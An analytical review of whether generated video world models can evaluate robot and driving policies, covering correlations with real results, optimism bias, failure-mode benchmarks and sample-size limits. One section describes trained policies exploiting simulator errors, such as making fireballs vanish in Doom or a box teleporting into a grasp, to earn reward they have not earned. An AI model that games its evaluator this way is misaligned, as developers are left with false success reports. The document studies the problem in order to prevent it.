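The highest correlations come from policies on RoboArena, a public leaderboard that ranks general-purpose robot policies by their performance on real arms. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted and real results for six of these policies in the same 90 sessions, a total of 540 comparisons. The paper's world model, HF-WM, generated a video for each session, and the language model GPT-5 classified the task as a success or failure. The correlation was 0.983 and MMRV was 0.002. Only one pair of policies contributed to MMRV. HF-WM predicted that they would tie, but they differed by one success in the real sessions.

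Tu and colleagues also measured how far the predicted success rates were from the real ones, which r and MMRV don't show. The average gap was 2.4 percentage points, or about two sessions in 90. Veo's predictions were much less accurate and were too low throughout. A small gap doesn't mean that the model was right about every session, because a false success in one session and a false failure in another cancel out in the total.

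HF-WM's result is good evidence that a world model can predict what a given series of movements will achieve, but weaker evidence that a policy would behave the same way inside the model as in the real world. For each session, HF-WM received the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, then generated the rest. This appears to be a replay, in which the policy never responded to the generated images. In a closed-loop test, the policy could miss a badly drawn cup, and the next images would follow from that miss. A replay avoids this problem. The recorded actions may also reveal the result. If the real robot dropped a cup and reached down for it again, the action sequence includes the second reach, and a model trained on many recordings might infer that the cup had fallen.

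Two other teams used the same leaderboard. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* presents WorldArena, a system that combines a fast video model with an automatic judge that follows a scoring guide. Over 4,188 rollouts by eight policies, its results had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, from the video company Runway, reports a correlation of 0.986 and an MMRV of 0 for Runway's own model. Those figures cover a subset of the policies, chosen for comparison with PolaRiS, another evaluation system, which had a correlation of 0.98 and also ranked them perfectly. Across all eight policies, Runway's evaluators identified the best and the worst but put some of the six in between in the wrong order. Runway states that it tested rankings, not absolute success rates.

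These three results support one another less than they seem to. All of them rely on one leaderboard and probably on many of the same policies, so anything unusual about those policies would affect all three. The real results were also public, so a developer could keep adjusting a model or its judge until it ranked the policies correctly, even without meaning to.

### GigaWorld-1

In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which properties make a world model good at evaluating policies. Their benchmark contains 2,989 recorded trajectories from eight tasks. About half come from people steering the robot and half from policies, including failures. They also collected 324,000 generated segments from more than 100 teams in a public competition. At 20 to 30 segments per full attempt, this is about 11,000 to 16,000 attempts.

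Three people scored each generated attempt from 0 to 3. A score of 2 or 3 meant that it ended the way the real attempt had, and a score of 0 or 1 meant that it didn't. Within each pair, the higher score went to better-looking video. The team then checked which automatic measures of video quality agreed with these scores. A measure of whether objects keep their appearance correlated with the scores at 0.88. A measure of whether the background stays stable correlated at −0.45, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background but is useless as a test. Some of the agreement with visual quality is built in, since the scorers had already given better-looking video higher scores.

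*GigaWorld-1* reports a headline improvement of 14.9% in "evaluator-alignment metrics" over strong competitors. This is the gain in an average of six measures of video quality, which was 0.683 for its model and 0.595 for the best general-purpose video model. The average does not measure how well predicted success rates match real ones. One of the six measures, which compares written descriptions of the generated and real videos, had a correlation of only 0.11 with the human scores.

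The more relevant test is a closed-loop comparison on four tasks: putting a banana in a basket, putting a bowl on a plate, folding paper boxes, and pouring fries into a box. GigaWorld-1's success rates followed the real ones fairly closely, while competing models often predicted too many successes. Ma and colleagues graph these results but give no correlation. They kept the test episodes out of the training data, but the policy runs in both the training and test sets came from versions of the same policy, GigaBrain.

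Eight-second results may not carry over to longer tasks. In a test of six video models that each ran for 40 seconds, even the best model, which had an added memory of earlier frames, drifted from reality. A standard measure of the difference between its generated frames and real ones tripled from the first eight seconds to the last eight. The Veo comparison stopped at eight seconds, so it didn't test for this.

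### What six or eight policies can show

A correlation over a handful of policies has a wide margin of error. Statisticians estimate it by converting r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n points. They add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and convert back. The table applies this to four published results. *WoVR+* has not come up yet: *WoVR+* (2026) compares two policies on three tasks, with 120 real and 120 generated rollouts for each combination.

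| Study | Points | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues, kinds of change | 4 | 0.86 | −0.58 to 0.997 |
| *WoVR+*, pairs of task and policy | 6 | 0.97 | 0.74 to 0.997 |
| Tu and colleagues, policies | 6 | 0.983 | 0.85 to 0.998 |
| *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, policies | 8 | 0.989 | 0.94 to 0.998 |

A correlation across only four policies is almost no evidence on its own, however many trials each policy had. A very high r across six or eight policies shows that the relation is real. Chance would put eight policies in exactly the right order only once in 40,320 attempts.

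The intervals assume that the policies are a random sample of those the simulator will later be used to evaluate, which is never true. The spread of the policies' success rates also matters. Suppose that three poor policies really succeed in 10%, 12% and 14% of trials and three good ones in 80%, 82% and 84%. A simulator predicts 14%, 12% and 10% for the poor ones and 84%, 82% and 80% for the good ones. It reverses the order within both groups, but r is 0.996 and MMRV is only 0.03. Any simulator whose predictions separate working policies from broken ones will do well on such a set. Developers more often have to choose between successive versions of a policy, whose success rates may differ by two percentage points.

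Combining results from different tasks and policies has a similar effect. In *WoVR+*, the six data points come from only two policies, so much of the correlation may reflect differences in task difficulty. A simulator could get a high r by producing lower success rates for folding a towel than for lifting a block, for example, even if its results did not distinguish the two policies.

Developers also cannot assume that a correlation measured with one version of a world model still applies after they retrain it. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, changed only how their model compresses and reconstructs video frames, and the correlation between its policy evaluations and real ones rose by up to 0.45. Another change could lower the correlation by as much.

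### Policies unlike those the simulator learned from

A world model learns from recordings of particular policies and people. If a new policy moves differently, the model has to predict the results of movements it has seldom seen. Quevedo and colleagues provide the clearest numbers on this in the first version of their work on the system now called WorldGym. They used LIBERO, a hand-built simulator, in place of the real world, which gave them exact results for comparison.

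They began with OpenVLA, an openly available policy whose LIBERO runs were part of the world model's training data. On four groups of tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 91%, 72%, 56% and 47% of attempts, while the world model predicted 69%, 56%, 28% and 16%. The predicted and actual rates have a correlation of 0.98 and an MMRV of 0, although the predictions are too low by 24 points on average. The team then made three unfamiliar policies by adding random noise to OpenVLA's actions. The world model also ranked these correctly, but its predictions were far too high.

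Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the model preserves rankings. It does within each set, but not when both sets are combined in one table with OpenVLA's four results averaged.

| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| OpenVLA with a little noise | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| OpenVLA with more noise | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA with the most noise | 0.00 | 0.12 |

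The model now ranks a policy that almost always fails above one that succeeds two times in three. The correlation over the four policies is about 0.47 and MMRV is about 0.29. The predictions have large margins of error (the 0.50 has a standard error of 0.15), so the order of the top two could be due to chance. But the predictions don't show a real difference of 58 points, and that is much harder to attribute to chance. The error changed direction between the familiar policy and the unfamiliar ones, whereas a reliable ranking requires a similar error for every policy.

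Random noise is a crude way to make a new policy, and the model dates from 2025. The final version, *WorldGym*, was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It tests policies made for real robots, starting from real first images, and reports that simulated and real success rates "highly correlate." A third-party summary, Papernotes' *WorldGym*, gives the correlation as 0.78, well below the RoboArena results. At that correlation, a straight line through the points accounts for about 61% of the variation in success rates. According to the *WorldGym* project page, the model reproduces the robot's own motion faithfully but still has difficulty with realistic contact between robot and objects, which often decides whether a grasp succeeds.

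Other results are more encouraging. *WorldEval* (2025) compares four policies, and those that did well on real robots, such as DexVLA and π₀, also scored well in generated video, while OpenVLA scored poorly in both. Tu and colleagues list no runs by the six leaderboard policies in HF-WM's training data, so its accurate predictions were for policies it had not learned from. They also trained HF-WM on deliberately altered actions, such as opening the gripper too early, to teach it what failure looks like. This may be why it avoided WorldGym's error. WorldGym's noise test would be worth repeating on HF-WM, with the policies acting in a closed loop.

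For now, a developer can reasonably use a generated world to compare versions of a policy that the world model already predicts well. The case for doing so is much weaker if the policy has a new design or has learned in training to move in a new way.

### Driving

Results from robot arms do not carry over to cars. An arm on a table succeeds in perhaps half its attempts, so 80 trials produce plenty of failures to compare. A driving policy nearly ready for release may finish 999 of 1,000 ordinary encounters without trouble. Over 1,000 matched encounters each, eight such policies would differ by one or two failures, mostly through luck. A correlation between their simulated and real success rates would therefore be meaningless. Engineers have to compare quantities that vary in every encounter instead, such as when the car begins to brake, its path, and the smallest gap it leaves.

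Choromanski and colleagues note that simulation has already shown "substantial predictive signal" for autonomous driving. However, they cite CARLA, a hand-built simulator from 2017, so the remark does not establish whether results in generated worlds predict real results.

The driving systems described earlier don't answer this question either, because Waymo's announcement, the coverage of Wayve's GAIA-3, and NVIDIA's OmniDreams report give no figures from matched real drives.

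Developers can test the perception step without a closed loop by giving a perception network generated sensor data. ZYT compared an object detector's results on generated and real camera data, and they agreed less for the fast version of the world model, the one that can support a closed-loop test. A policy in that test would therefore sometimes react to different objects from those the real cameras had recorded.

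Even good agreement on such a test might not show whether the detector makes the same mistakes in real and generated footage, which matters most for safety. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 50 in real footage at dusk, but only one in 500 in generated footage because the image is slightly cleaner. The policy will then meet a tenth as many undetected pedestrians in the generated world as it would on the road. Overall agreement would hardly change, because the detector finds nearly every pedestrian in both. Odd textures in the generated video can also hide pedestrians that a real camera would show clearly, and the developers would then waste time on a fault that their cars don't have. To separate these cases, engineers need to count misses in real and generated footage by light, weather, distance and type of road user, and do the same for lidar.

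Such a test covers only perception. Even if the detector behaves identically on real and simulated footage, the simulated car may brake better than the real one, or the simulated drivers may give way more readily than real ones. Only matched drives test perception, braking and the behavior of other drivers together.

### An experiment that would settle the question

For robot arms, an independent laboratory could settle the question with a larger, stricter version of the tests teams already run. It would freeze one version of a world model and collect about 20 policies from several developers. Half should come from groups whose recordings were not used to train the model. The set should include pairs of policies that perform almost equally well and a few policies deliberately made worse.

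Each policy would run in a closed loop 400 times on a real arm and 400 times in the generated world, starting from the same images. The laboratory would publish the predictions before the real trials began, so that nobody could adjust the simulator afterwards. The same people would score both sets of videos by the same rules.

With 400 trials per policy, the laboratory would know each real success rate to within five percentage points. With 20 policies, a correlation of 0.95 would have an interval of 0.88 to 0.98, narrower than any of the intervals above that rest on four or six data points. This much testing is feasible, since Ma and colleagues cite 100 hours of human work for 2,500 real trials of OpenVLA, and at that rate all 8,000 trials would take about 320 hours.

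The laboratory should also set its pass mark in advance. For example, it might require the predicted success rate to be within five percentage points of the real one for 18 of the 20 policies, and the predicted ranking within near-equal pairs to match the real ranking. A driving version could use a test track with soft dummies for pedestrians and score braking times and gaps instead of successes.

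The most informative comparison would be between the familiar and the unfamiliar policies. If the simulator underestimated both by about 15 points, engineers could still use it by adding 15 points to its predictions. If it underestimated the familiar policies and overestimated the unfamiliar ones, as WorldGym's first version did, a correction based on the familiar policies would make its predictions for the unfamiliar ones even worse.

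## Do generated worlds reproduce the failures that matter?

A simulator can predict a policy's success rate exactly and still show the wrong failures. Suppose a kitchen robot fails in 20 of 100 real attempts to put a glass on a shelf, each time because the glass slips from its gripper. In the generated world it also fails in 20 of 100 attempts, but there it reaches for the wrong glass. Developers who relied on the generated world would improve how the policy recognises objects, and the robot would keep dropping glasses. Correlations and rankings can't reveal this error because they use only the number of successes.

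A success rate also doesn't measure harm. In the Veo study, a robot told to close a laptop shut it on a pair of scissors, completing the task but risking damage to the laptop.

### Optimism bias

Most recordings used to train robots show people completing tasks, and developers often discard failed attempts. A world model trained on these recordings therefore has thousands of training examples of a gripper closing around a cup and lifting it, but very few of a gripper closing beside the cup. It may learn that the cup usually rises after the gripper closes, but not that the cup rises only if the gripper is holding it. When a policy misses the cup, the model may show it rising anyway. Researchers call this *optimism bias*, a world model's tendency to show an action succeeding when it would really fail.

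Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, describe such a prediction as the product of two parts:

p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action).

A world model's prediction depends on what usually follows from the starting scene and on what the action changes. Suppose the starting scene makes a lifted cup 50 times as likely as a cup left on the table, and a missed grasp cuts that ratio by a factor of ten. After a missed grasp, the model will still show the cup lifted five times as often as left on the table.

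The team measured the bias by spoiling successful movements in six ways. For example, they halved the command that closes the hand, opened the hand while it was carrying the object, tilted the wrists by 46 degrees, or made the arm overshoot by 30%. Each world model generated one video from the original movement and one from the spoiled movement, both starting from the same image. A vision-language model then compared seven late frames from the two videos. If most of them showed the object in the same place or state, the world model had failed to reproduce the effect of the fault.

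Twelve model configurations preserved the effect of the fault in 12.8% to 87.2% of cases. The six that take robot commands as input, as a policy test requires, reached only 12.8% to 48.7%. After extra training on one robot's recordings, the smaller version of DreamDojo showed normal tasks being completed in 92% of cases, up from 14%, but the share of faults it preserved fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. Making the model larger didn't improve fault preservation either.

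The other six configurations take instructions in words. One of them, Wan2.2, received a picture of a milk carton on a plate and text saying that the robot tries to lift the carton and fails, but its video shows the robot lifting the carton cleanly. An automatic check for distorted or vanishing objects passed all 16 frames it examined, so a test of image quality would have rated this video excellent.

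These scores have two weaknesses. First, Yang and colleagues assumed that the spoiled movements would fail and did not run them on a robot, and some of their texts describe a successful ending. In one, the robot grasps an apple with a bent wrist and then places it in the crate, so a video showing this follows the instruction. Second, the comparison can't distinguish two successes from two failures. The larger DreamDojo, without the extra training, completed only 18% of normal tasks, so many of its matching pairs probably show the robot failing twice. Those pairs would show that the model is insensitive to the action, which also makes a simulator useless, but not that it is optimistic. The evidence is stronger for the version with extra training, which completed 92% of normal tasks and preserved only 12.8% of the faults.

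### How the bias distorts a success rate

Let s be a policy's real success rate, f the share of its real failures that the generated world turns into successes, and m the share of its real successes that the generated world turns into failures. The predicted success rate is then

p = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f = f + (1 − m − f)s.

The apparent success rate rises most for weak policies because they have more failures for the model to turn into successes. If f is 10% and m is zero, a policy that really succeeds in 10% of trials appears to succeed in 19%, while one that really succeeds in 90% appears to succeed in 91%.

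In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their own world model with a baseline and found that the baseline overestimated success most for the weakest policies. They used 240 action sequences from four policies on three two-armed tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. People judged the generated videos, and the team compared their verdicts with the results in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator. The baseline's predicted success rate, p, followed the line p = 0.087 + 0.919s, where s is the success rate in RoboTwin. On average, the baseline added about nine percentage points for a policy that always failed and about one point for a policy that succeeded 90% of the time. Where success rates were low, its videos showed completed tasks after failed grasps.

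The average error in success rate was 12.92 percentage points for the baseline and 7.08 for DreamTrue. Each of the 24 combinations of task, version and policy had only ten action sequences, so these averages correspond to total discrepancies of 31 and 17 successes. DreamTrue had also trained on RoboTwin recordings, and the policies did not respond to the generated images. The result is therefore evidence that DreamTrue can predict what given movements achieve in the RoboTwin simulator, but weaker evidence about closed-loop tests of a real robot.

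### Reason, stage and boundary

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) compared the failures of robot policies, not just their success rates. The team ran the policies in a closed loop in seven world models and three reference settings.

| Reference setting | Tasks | Policies per task | Reference rollouts | World models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, simulated single arm | 10 | 3 | 1,500 | 6 |
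| RoboTwin, simulated pair of arms | 20 | 5 | 5,000 | 7 |
| G1, real humanoid robot | 2 | 4 | 400 | 6 |

Each generated rollout had the same policy, instruction, first image and starting position as a reference rollout. Two experts labelled every failure, and a third settled their disagreements.

One task concerns the *reason* for failure. A planning failure means that the robot chose the wrong object, step or order. An execution failure means that it tried the right step but, for instance, missed or dropped the object. If P and E are the shares of all rollouts that end in each kind of failure, the error is

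½ (|P_ref − P_gen| + |E_ref − E_gen|).

For the kitchen robot above, P is 0 in reality and 0.20 in the generated world, while E is 0.20 in reality and 0 in the generated world. The error is 0.20, although the success rates are identical.

Another task concerns the stage at which an attempt fails. The team divided each robot task into steps such as reaching, grasping and placing, and the experts marked the earliest step at which the attempt was lost. The stage error adds up the differences in failure rate between the reference setting and the generated world over all steps, so it can range from 0 to 2. A separate correlation measures whether the policies that fail most at a given step in the reference setting also fail most at that step in the generated world.

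For RoboTwin, the team also reran the policies in the simulator from the same starting scenes, so the first row below shows how much the results vary by chance.

| Evaluator | Success-rate correlation | Error in reason | Error in stage | Stage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, second run | 0.942 | 0.061 | 0.094 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.159 | 0.655 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | 0.184 | 0.721 | −0.004 |
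| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.171 | 0.633 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | 0.211 | 0.783 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.236 | 0.751 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | 0.335 | 0.817 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | 0.224 | 0.667 | −0.123 |

Every stage correlation is close to zero, so a developer could not use any of the seven models to find out which policy is worst at grasping and which is worst at placing. In one task, the robot sorts three blocks by size. One policy failed in RoboTwin while grasping the smallest block in 66% of rollouts and while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo the figures were 6% and 46%, which would have led a developer to work on placing instead of grasping.

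The table is weaker evidence for the claim that a model can match success rates and still get the failures wrong. Six of the seven models hardly matched the success rates, and only DW05 came moderately close. The benchmark did not include HF-WM, which had predicted success rates far more accurately. The benchmark's test was also harder in one respect, because it compared policies within each task, and three of the five policies were the same policy trained on different amounts of data.

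The third task concerns the boundary between success and failure. The team moved, turned or resized one object in small steps until the policy's success rate in the simulator changed by at least 30 percentage points between neighbouring steps. They selected 60 such pairs of steps for each simulator, measured them again with fresh runs, and ran the policy ten times at each step of every pair in each world model. The best world model for each kind of change identified the step with the lower success rate in only 68.5% of pairs for position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size. A second set of simulator runs identified it in 95% to 100%.

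The models also underestimated the changes in success rate. In RoboTwin, one policy picked up a bottle in every run when the bottle was turned by 60 degrees and in none when it was turned by 80. Four models showed the policy improving, one showed no change, and two showed a fall of only 20 points. Across all models and pairs, 95.2% of the predicted changes were smaller than the true ones. This figure overstates the problem because the pairs were chosen for their large changes, and no prediction can exceed a fall from 100% to 0%. But the average errors of 46 to 72 points are still far too large for the models to be used to find how far a bottle can turn before the policy fails.

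In LIBERO the models did even worse, predicting the correct direction of change in at most 17.5% of pairs. A prediction of no change counts as wrong, and many models predicted no change because they showed the policy failing under both conditions. When a book's angle was changed from 40 to 50 degrees, one policy's success rate fell from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% at both angles.

The G1 tests compared generated failures with those of a real robot sweeping up rubbish and collecting clothes. The lowest errors, 0.09 for failure reason and 0.34 for failure stage, were lower than the best RoboTwin results. A2World was the most accurate for sweeping and GE-Sim 2.0 for clothes, so the ranking on one task did not hold for the other. The G1 tests did not cover boundaries.

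### What the camera does not show

Many wrong failures begin at contact. Annotators working with Yang and colleagues found solid objects clearly passing through each other in about 70% of the videos from both DreamDojo models that they examined, and in 7% of those from Happy Horse, a commercial video generator. Contact errors are worse with small objects, as Choromanski and colleagues saw in Veo, because an error of a few pixels can determine whether a gripper holds the object. An object may also change into something else while the arm briefly hides it. In one video, a dark cloth passed behind the robot's arms, and a steel kettle, a yellow plate and something like a tomato appeared in its place.

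Better-looking physics reduces these errors but doesn't remove the bias. Happy Horse had the most consistent objects of the 12 configurations but preserved only 56.4% of the faults.

Force and friction are harder to learn because a camera doesn't record them. A weak grip can look like a firm one until the object slips. Across four models, annotators saw signs of optimism bias in an average of about two thirds of the cases with a weakened grip, but only about one third of those with a tilted wrist, which is visible. The samples for each model were small. DreamDojo's larger version also often got free fall wrong, even though it is visible, with objects floating or failing to accelerate in 54 of 90 videos.

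More video can't fully solve the problem of quantities that a camera can't see, such as the weight of a milk carton or the depth of water on a road. A full carton looks like an empty one, so a model working from a picture should predict that the same grip will sometimes hold and sometimes slip. A developer can check whether it does by running the scene with many random seeds. If the carton rises every time, the model is leaving out an outcome that the image allows.

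Long rollouts add *drift*, the build-up of errors that Ma and colleagues measured over 40 seconds. Drift can come from the images and also from the robot's joint positions, which most robot policies receive as well. Six of the seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested calculated these positions from the policy's commands instead of predicting them. But a gripper that closes on a cup stops at the width of the cup, whatever the command was. If the simulator's output shows the gripper completely closed, the policy may try again as if it had missed the cup, and the rollout then departs from what a real robot would have done.

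Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *ProWorld* by training one network to predict both the images and the measured joint positions. They report stable rollouts on tasks that often take more than half a minute, including tying a knot.

### When the judge is too generous

A judge can misread even a perfect video and record a false success. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a vision-language judge scored rollouts about one point higher than people did and passed scenes in which nothing had changed. Such errors increase f in the formula above, as optimism bias does, so people have to score a sample of the same videos to distinguish judge error from optimism bias. Comparing success rates alone can't do this.

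The judge that Yang and colleagues used agreed with human annotators in 87.8% of cases. But for Happy Horse, it found only a third of the cases in which people saw optimism bias, and it never reported bias where they saw none. Happy Horse's true score is therefore probably lower than 56.4%.

The rules for judging the videos also affect which failures are counted. Zhang and colleagues had two vision-language models score the generated videos and an expert settle the 10% of cases in which they disagreed. Under their instructions, a task counts as completed once the goal has been reached, even if the scene changes afterwards, and the judge ignores whether the robot proceeded properly. A robot that puts a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off would pass. These rules are reasonable for measuring ability, but a safety test would need to judge separately what the robot hit, dropped or crushed along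 the way.

### Training on failures

The obvious remedy is to train the world model on more failures. Wang and colleagues recorded failures in a conventional simulator, and the 71 hours of simulated recordings made up about 1% of ProWorld's training data. The researchers then compared generated and real success rates for three policies on four tasks. The table gives values from the straight lines they fitted to the 12 results.

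| Real success rate | Predicted without failure data | Predicted with failure data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 19% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 90% | 87% | 84% |

In the formula, f fell from about 18% to 11%, while m rose from about 6% to 7%. The simulated failures removed roughly two fifths of the false successes on real robots without any additional real failures. The correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, so a team that reported only the correlation would have missed most of the improvement.

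The same rates can also bias the estimate downwards. If they applied to a policy that really succeeds in 99% of trials, the improved model would show it failing in about 8% of rollouts, and roughly nine in ten of those failures would be false. This is because a good policy succeeds so often that successes wrongly shown as failures outnumber failures wrongly shown as successes. Veo's predictions were also too low. The LIBERO tests show why underestimates matter, since a model that shows the policy failing everywhere can't be used to find where it would really begin to fail.

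Li and colleagues used a method called *counterfactual post-training* to try to correct the world model without recording any failures. They shifted the end point of recorded movements, so that the gripper might miss, and had the model generate the result. No real video of these altered movements exists, but people can spot defects such as an object rising without being held. They trained a reward model on human labels for such defects, drawing on a collection of 44,900 labelled videos, and then used reinforcement learning to make the defects rarer. In 160 test scenes with altered movements, the number with a faulty interaction between robot and object fell from 77 to 10.

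That is a large improvement over the model's starting point, though an existing model, GE-Sim 2.0, already had only 12 faulty scenes. The reward also measures plausibility, not accuracy. A video of the gripper narrowly missing a cup can look natural even if the real gripper would have caught it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when an arm hides the contact, the reward model may rate a physically wrong outcome as plausible. A developer who uses either remedy still has to compare the generated failures with real ones, partly because a policy can learn to exploit any remaining errors.

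### What this implies for driving

These measurements all come from manipulation robots, so their percentages don't apply to cars. But the cause of optimism bias should be stronger in driving. Robot arms fail often enough for a laboratory to collect hundreds of failures in a week. At the rate human drivers have injury crashes in Waymo's cities, 10,000 hours of recorded driving at 25 mph would include about one such crash on average. A world model would therefore be trained on recordings that repeatedly show cars braking in time, pedestrians stepping back and gaps opening.

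Developers can add crash videos from other sources, and a general video model may already have learned from some. These videos teach the model what a crash looks like, but they rarely include a record of the steering and braking that led to it. So the model could generate a convincing crash on request and still fail to show one when the policy brakes too late.

Hybrids are better protected from this bias, since AlpaSim's record of a collision doesn't depend on how OmniDreams renders it. The bias could still enter if a network has learned the behaviour of other road users from uneventful traffic.

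Engineers could test a driving model for this bias more easily than a robot model, because the correct result is often certain. They could take a recording of a car stopping behind a parked lorry and remove the braking commands. At 50 km/h, a car 28 metres from the lorry must hit it after two seconds. If the lorry fades away, drives off or stays just ahead of the car, the model is biased.

The boundary test would also work for cars. In the earlier cut-in example, with a closing speed of 30 km/h and the EU's assumptions about braking, the car needs 7.9 metres to avoid a collision, so it should hit the other vehicle if the gap is seven metres and miss it if the gap is nine. A model that blurs this difference, as the robot models did with the turned bottle, can't be used to find the gap at which a policy becomes dangerous.

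Engineers have to measure f on failures alone, because a high overall success rate will hide it. Suppose a policy crashes in one of every 1,000 difficult real encounters, and the generated world turns half of those crashes into near misses. The predicted success rate is 99.95%, close to the real 99.9%, but the predicted crash risk is only half the real one. Soft dummies and dummy cars on a test track would provide real collisions for comparison. If a world model reproduced all of 100 such collisions, engineers could say with 95% confidence that it fails to reproduce fewer than about 3% of collisions of that kind.

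## Is a test independent if the policy was trained in the same world?

A world model's errors affect any policy that encounters them. They are more dangerous when developers also train the policy in that model, because training reinforces whatever scores well there. Suppose a cup occasionally jumps into an open gripper. Some attempts will succeed only because of the jump, so training will make the movements that preceded it more likely, and the finished policy may depend on it. If the developers then test the policy in the same world model, the cup will jump again and they will record a success.

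Using one world model to both train and evaluate policies is convenient. *Physical Canvas* (2026), for example, offers a single model for both purposes that predicts touch as well as images. In their survey of world models for embodied intelligence, Wang and colleagues call the danger *model exploitation* and advise developers to update a policy only where the world model has enough support for its predictions.

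### The fireballs that vanished

The best-known case is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a level of the video game Doom where the player dodges fireballs that monsters throw across a room. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a small world model on the recordings, and then trained a policy entirely inside that model. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

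In early experiments, the policy learned to move in a way that stopped the generated monsters from shooting. If a fireball began to form anyway, the policy's movements made it disappear. Nothing the player does in the real game has this effect. The policy could also read the world model's internal state, not just its predicted images, which made the model's weaknesses easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes such an agent as one that "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network."

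Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness as a remedy. Their world model predicts a range of possible next moments and samples one, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how far the samples stray from the most likely outcome. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and then ran each policy in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
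|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, slightly better than the two policies that looked almost perfect in the world model. A developer who chose among the five policies by their training scores would have picked the worst. At a temperature of 0.10, the generated monsters never fired whatever the policy did, so it did not need a trick to survive. This is an extreme case of optimism bias.

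A higher temperature helps because an exploit usually depends on the world responding in one particular way. If a fireball sometimes forms despite the exploit, the policy has to learn to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, the policy scored well above 820, the best published score at the time. But too much randomness makes the game too hard to learn from, and Ha and Schmidhuber found the best setting by trying all five policies in the real game. This is easy in Doom, but a robot developer would need a new set of real trials for every setting.

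Later theory suggests that the problem is general. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, as it is for any neural network. It also derives a "safe horizon", a rollout length within which developers can avoid a weaker form of exploitation. The proof shows that misranked pairs of policies exist, but not that training will find them or how much harm they would do.

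In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a policy learned to exploit an error in its world model. A humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. In the world model, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot, recorded its failed attempts, and used the recordings to correct the model. This is a good way to repair a known error, but the policy may learn to exploit a different one in another round of training.

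### False success in long rollouts

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why generated successes become less reliable as training goes on. The first is drift, which can turn a small error in the gripper's position into a grasp that never happened. The second is that, as the policy learns, its actions become less like those in the recordings the world model was trained on. Training then rewards false successes along with true ones.

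WoVR limits the damage from the world model's errors mainly by keeping predictions short. Some rollouts start from a recorded moment just before the decisive contact, often one where the current policy had failed, rather than from the beginning of the task. The world model then predicts the grasp but not the long approach to it. Jiang and colleagues also update the model once, partway through policy training. They train it on 1,500 runs of the original policy, improve the policy inside it, record 1,000 runs of the improved policy, and retrain the model on them.

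WoVR tests its policies in the simulator LIBERO, which also supplied the recordings and so stands in for the real world. LIBERO's own physics determines whether an attempt succeeds, so a policy cannot score there by exploiting errors in generated video. The clearest sign that long rollouts matter comes from LIBERO's longest tasks. Policies that had learned from one demonstration per task succeeded in 13.8% of attempts. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains policies in a world model, left that figure unchanged, while WoVR raised it to 35.8%. WoVR also uses a better video model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its shorter rollouts.

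Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep the long rollouts but trust some of them less. They trained a separate network to estimate how unreliable each eight-frame clip is, given the robot's actions. To make its training examples, they generated video from recorded actions and compared it with the real recordings in appearance, depth, motion and image quality. During policy training, the estimate reduces the reward:

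R̂ = (1 − αH) R,

where R is the original reward, H is the estimated unreliability from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.3, a success with an H of 0.8 earns 0.76 instead of 1.

A penalized success still receives much more reward than a failure, and in one important case the penalty has no effect. HaWMPO uses the same advantage formula as World-Gymnast, which divides by the group's standard deviation. If only one attempt in eight receives a reward, cutting that reward to 0.76 reduces the mean and the standard deviation in the same proportion, so the attempt keeps its advantage of about 2.5. A newly discovered exploit would look like this, with a single false success among seven failures. The penalty works only when a group contains several successes that differ in reliability. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their score is a proxy and does not guarantee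 correct physics.

The table shows success rates before and after training in a world model, all measured outside that model.

| Method | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR, one demonstration per task | LIBERO, four task groups | 40.5% | 69.5% |
| WoVR, all demonstrations | LIBERO, four task groups | 88.1% | 96.0% |
| HaWMPO | LIBERO, three task groups | 48.7% | 63.7% |
| HaWMPO | Real G1 robot, two tasks | 67.5% | 80.0% |
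| WoVR, as run by Chen and colleagues | Real G1 robot, two tasks | 67.5% | 72.5% |

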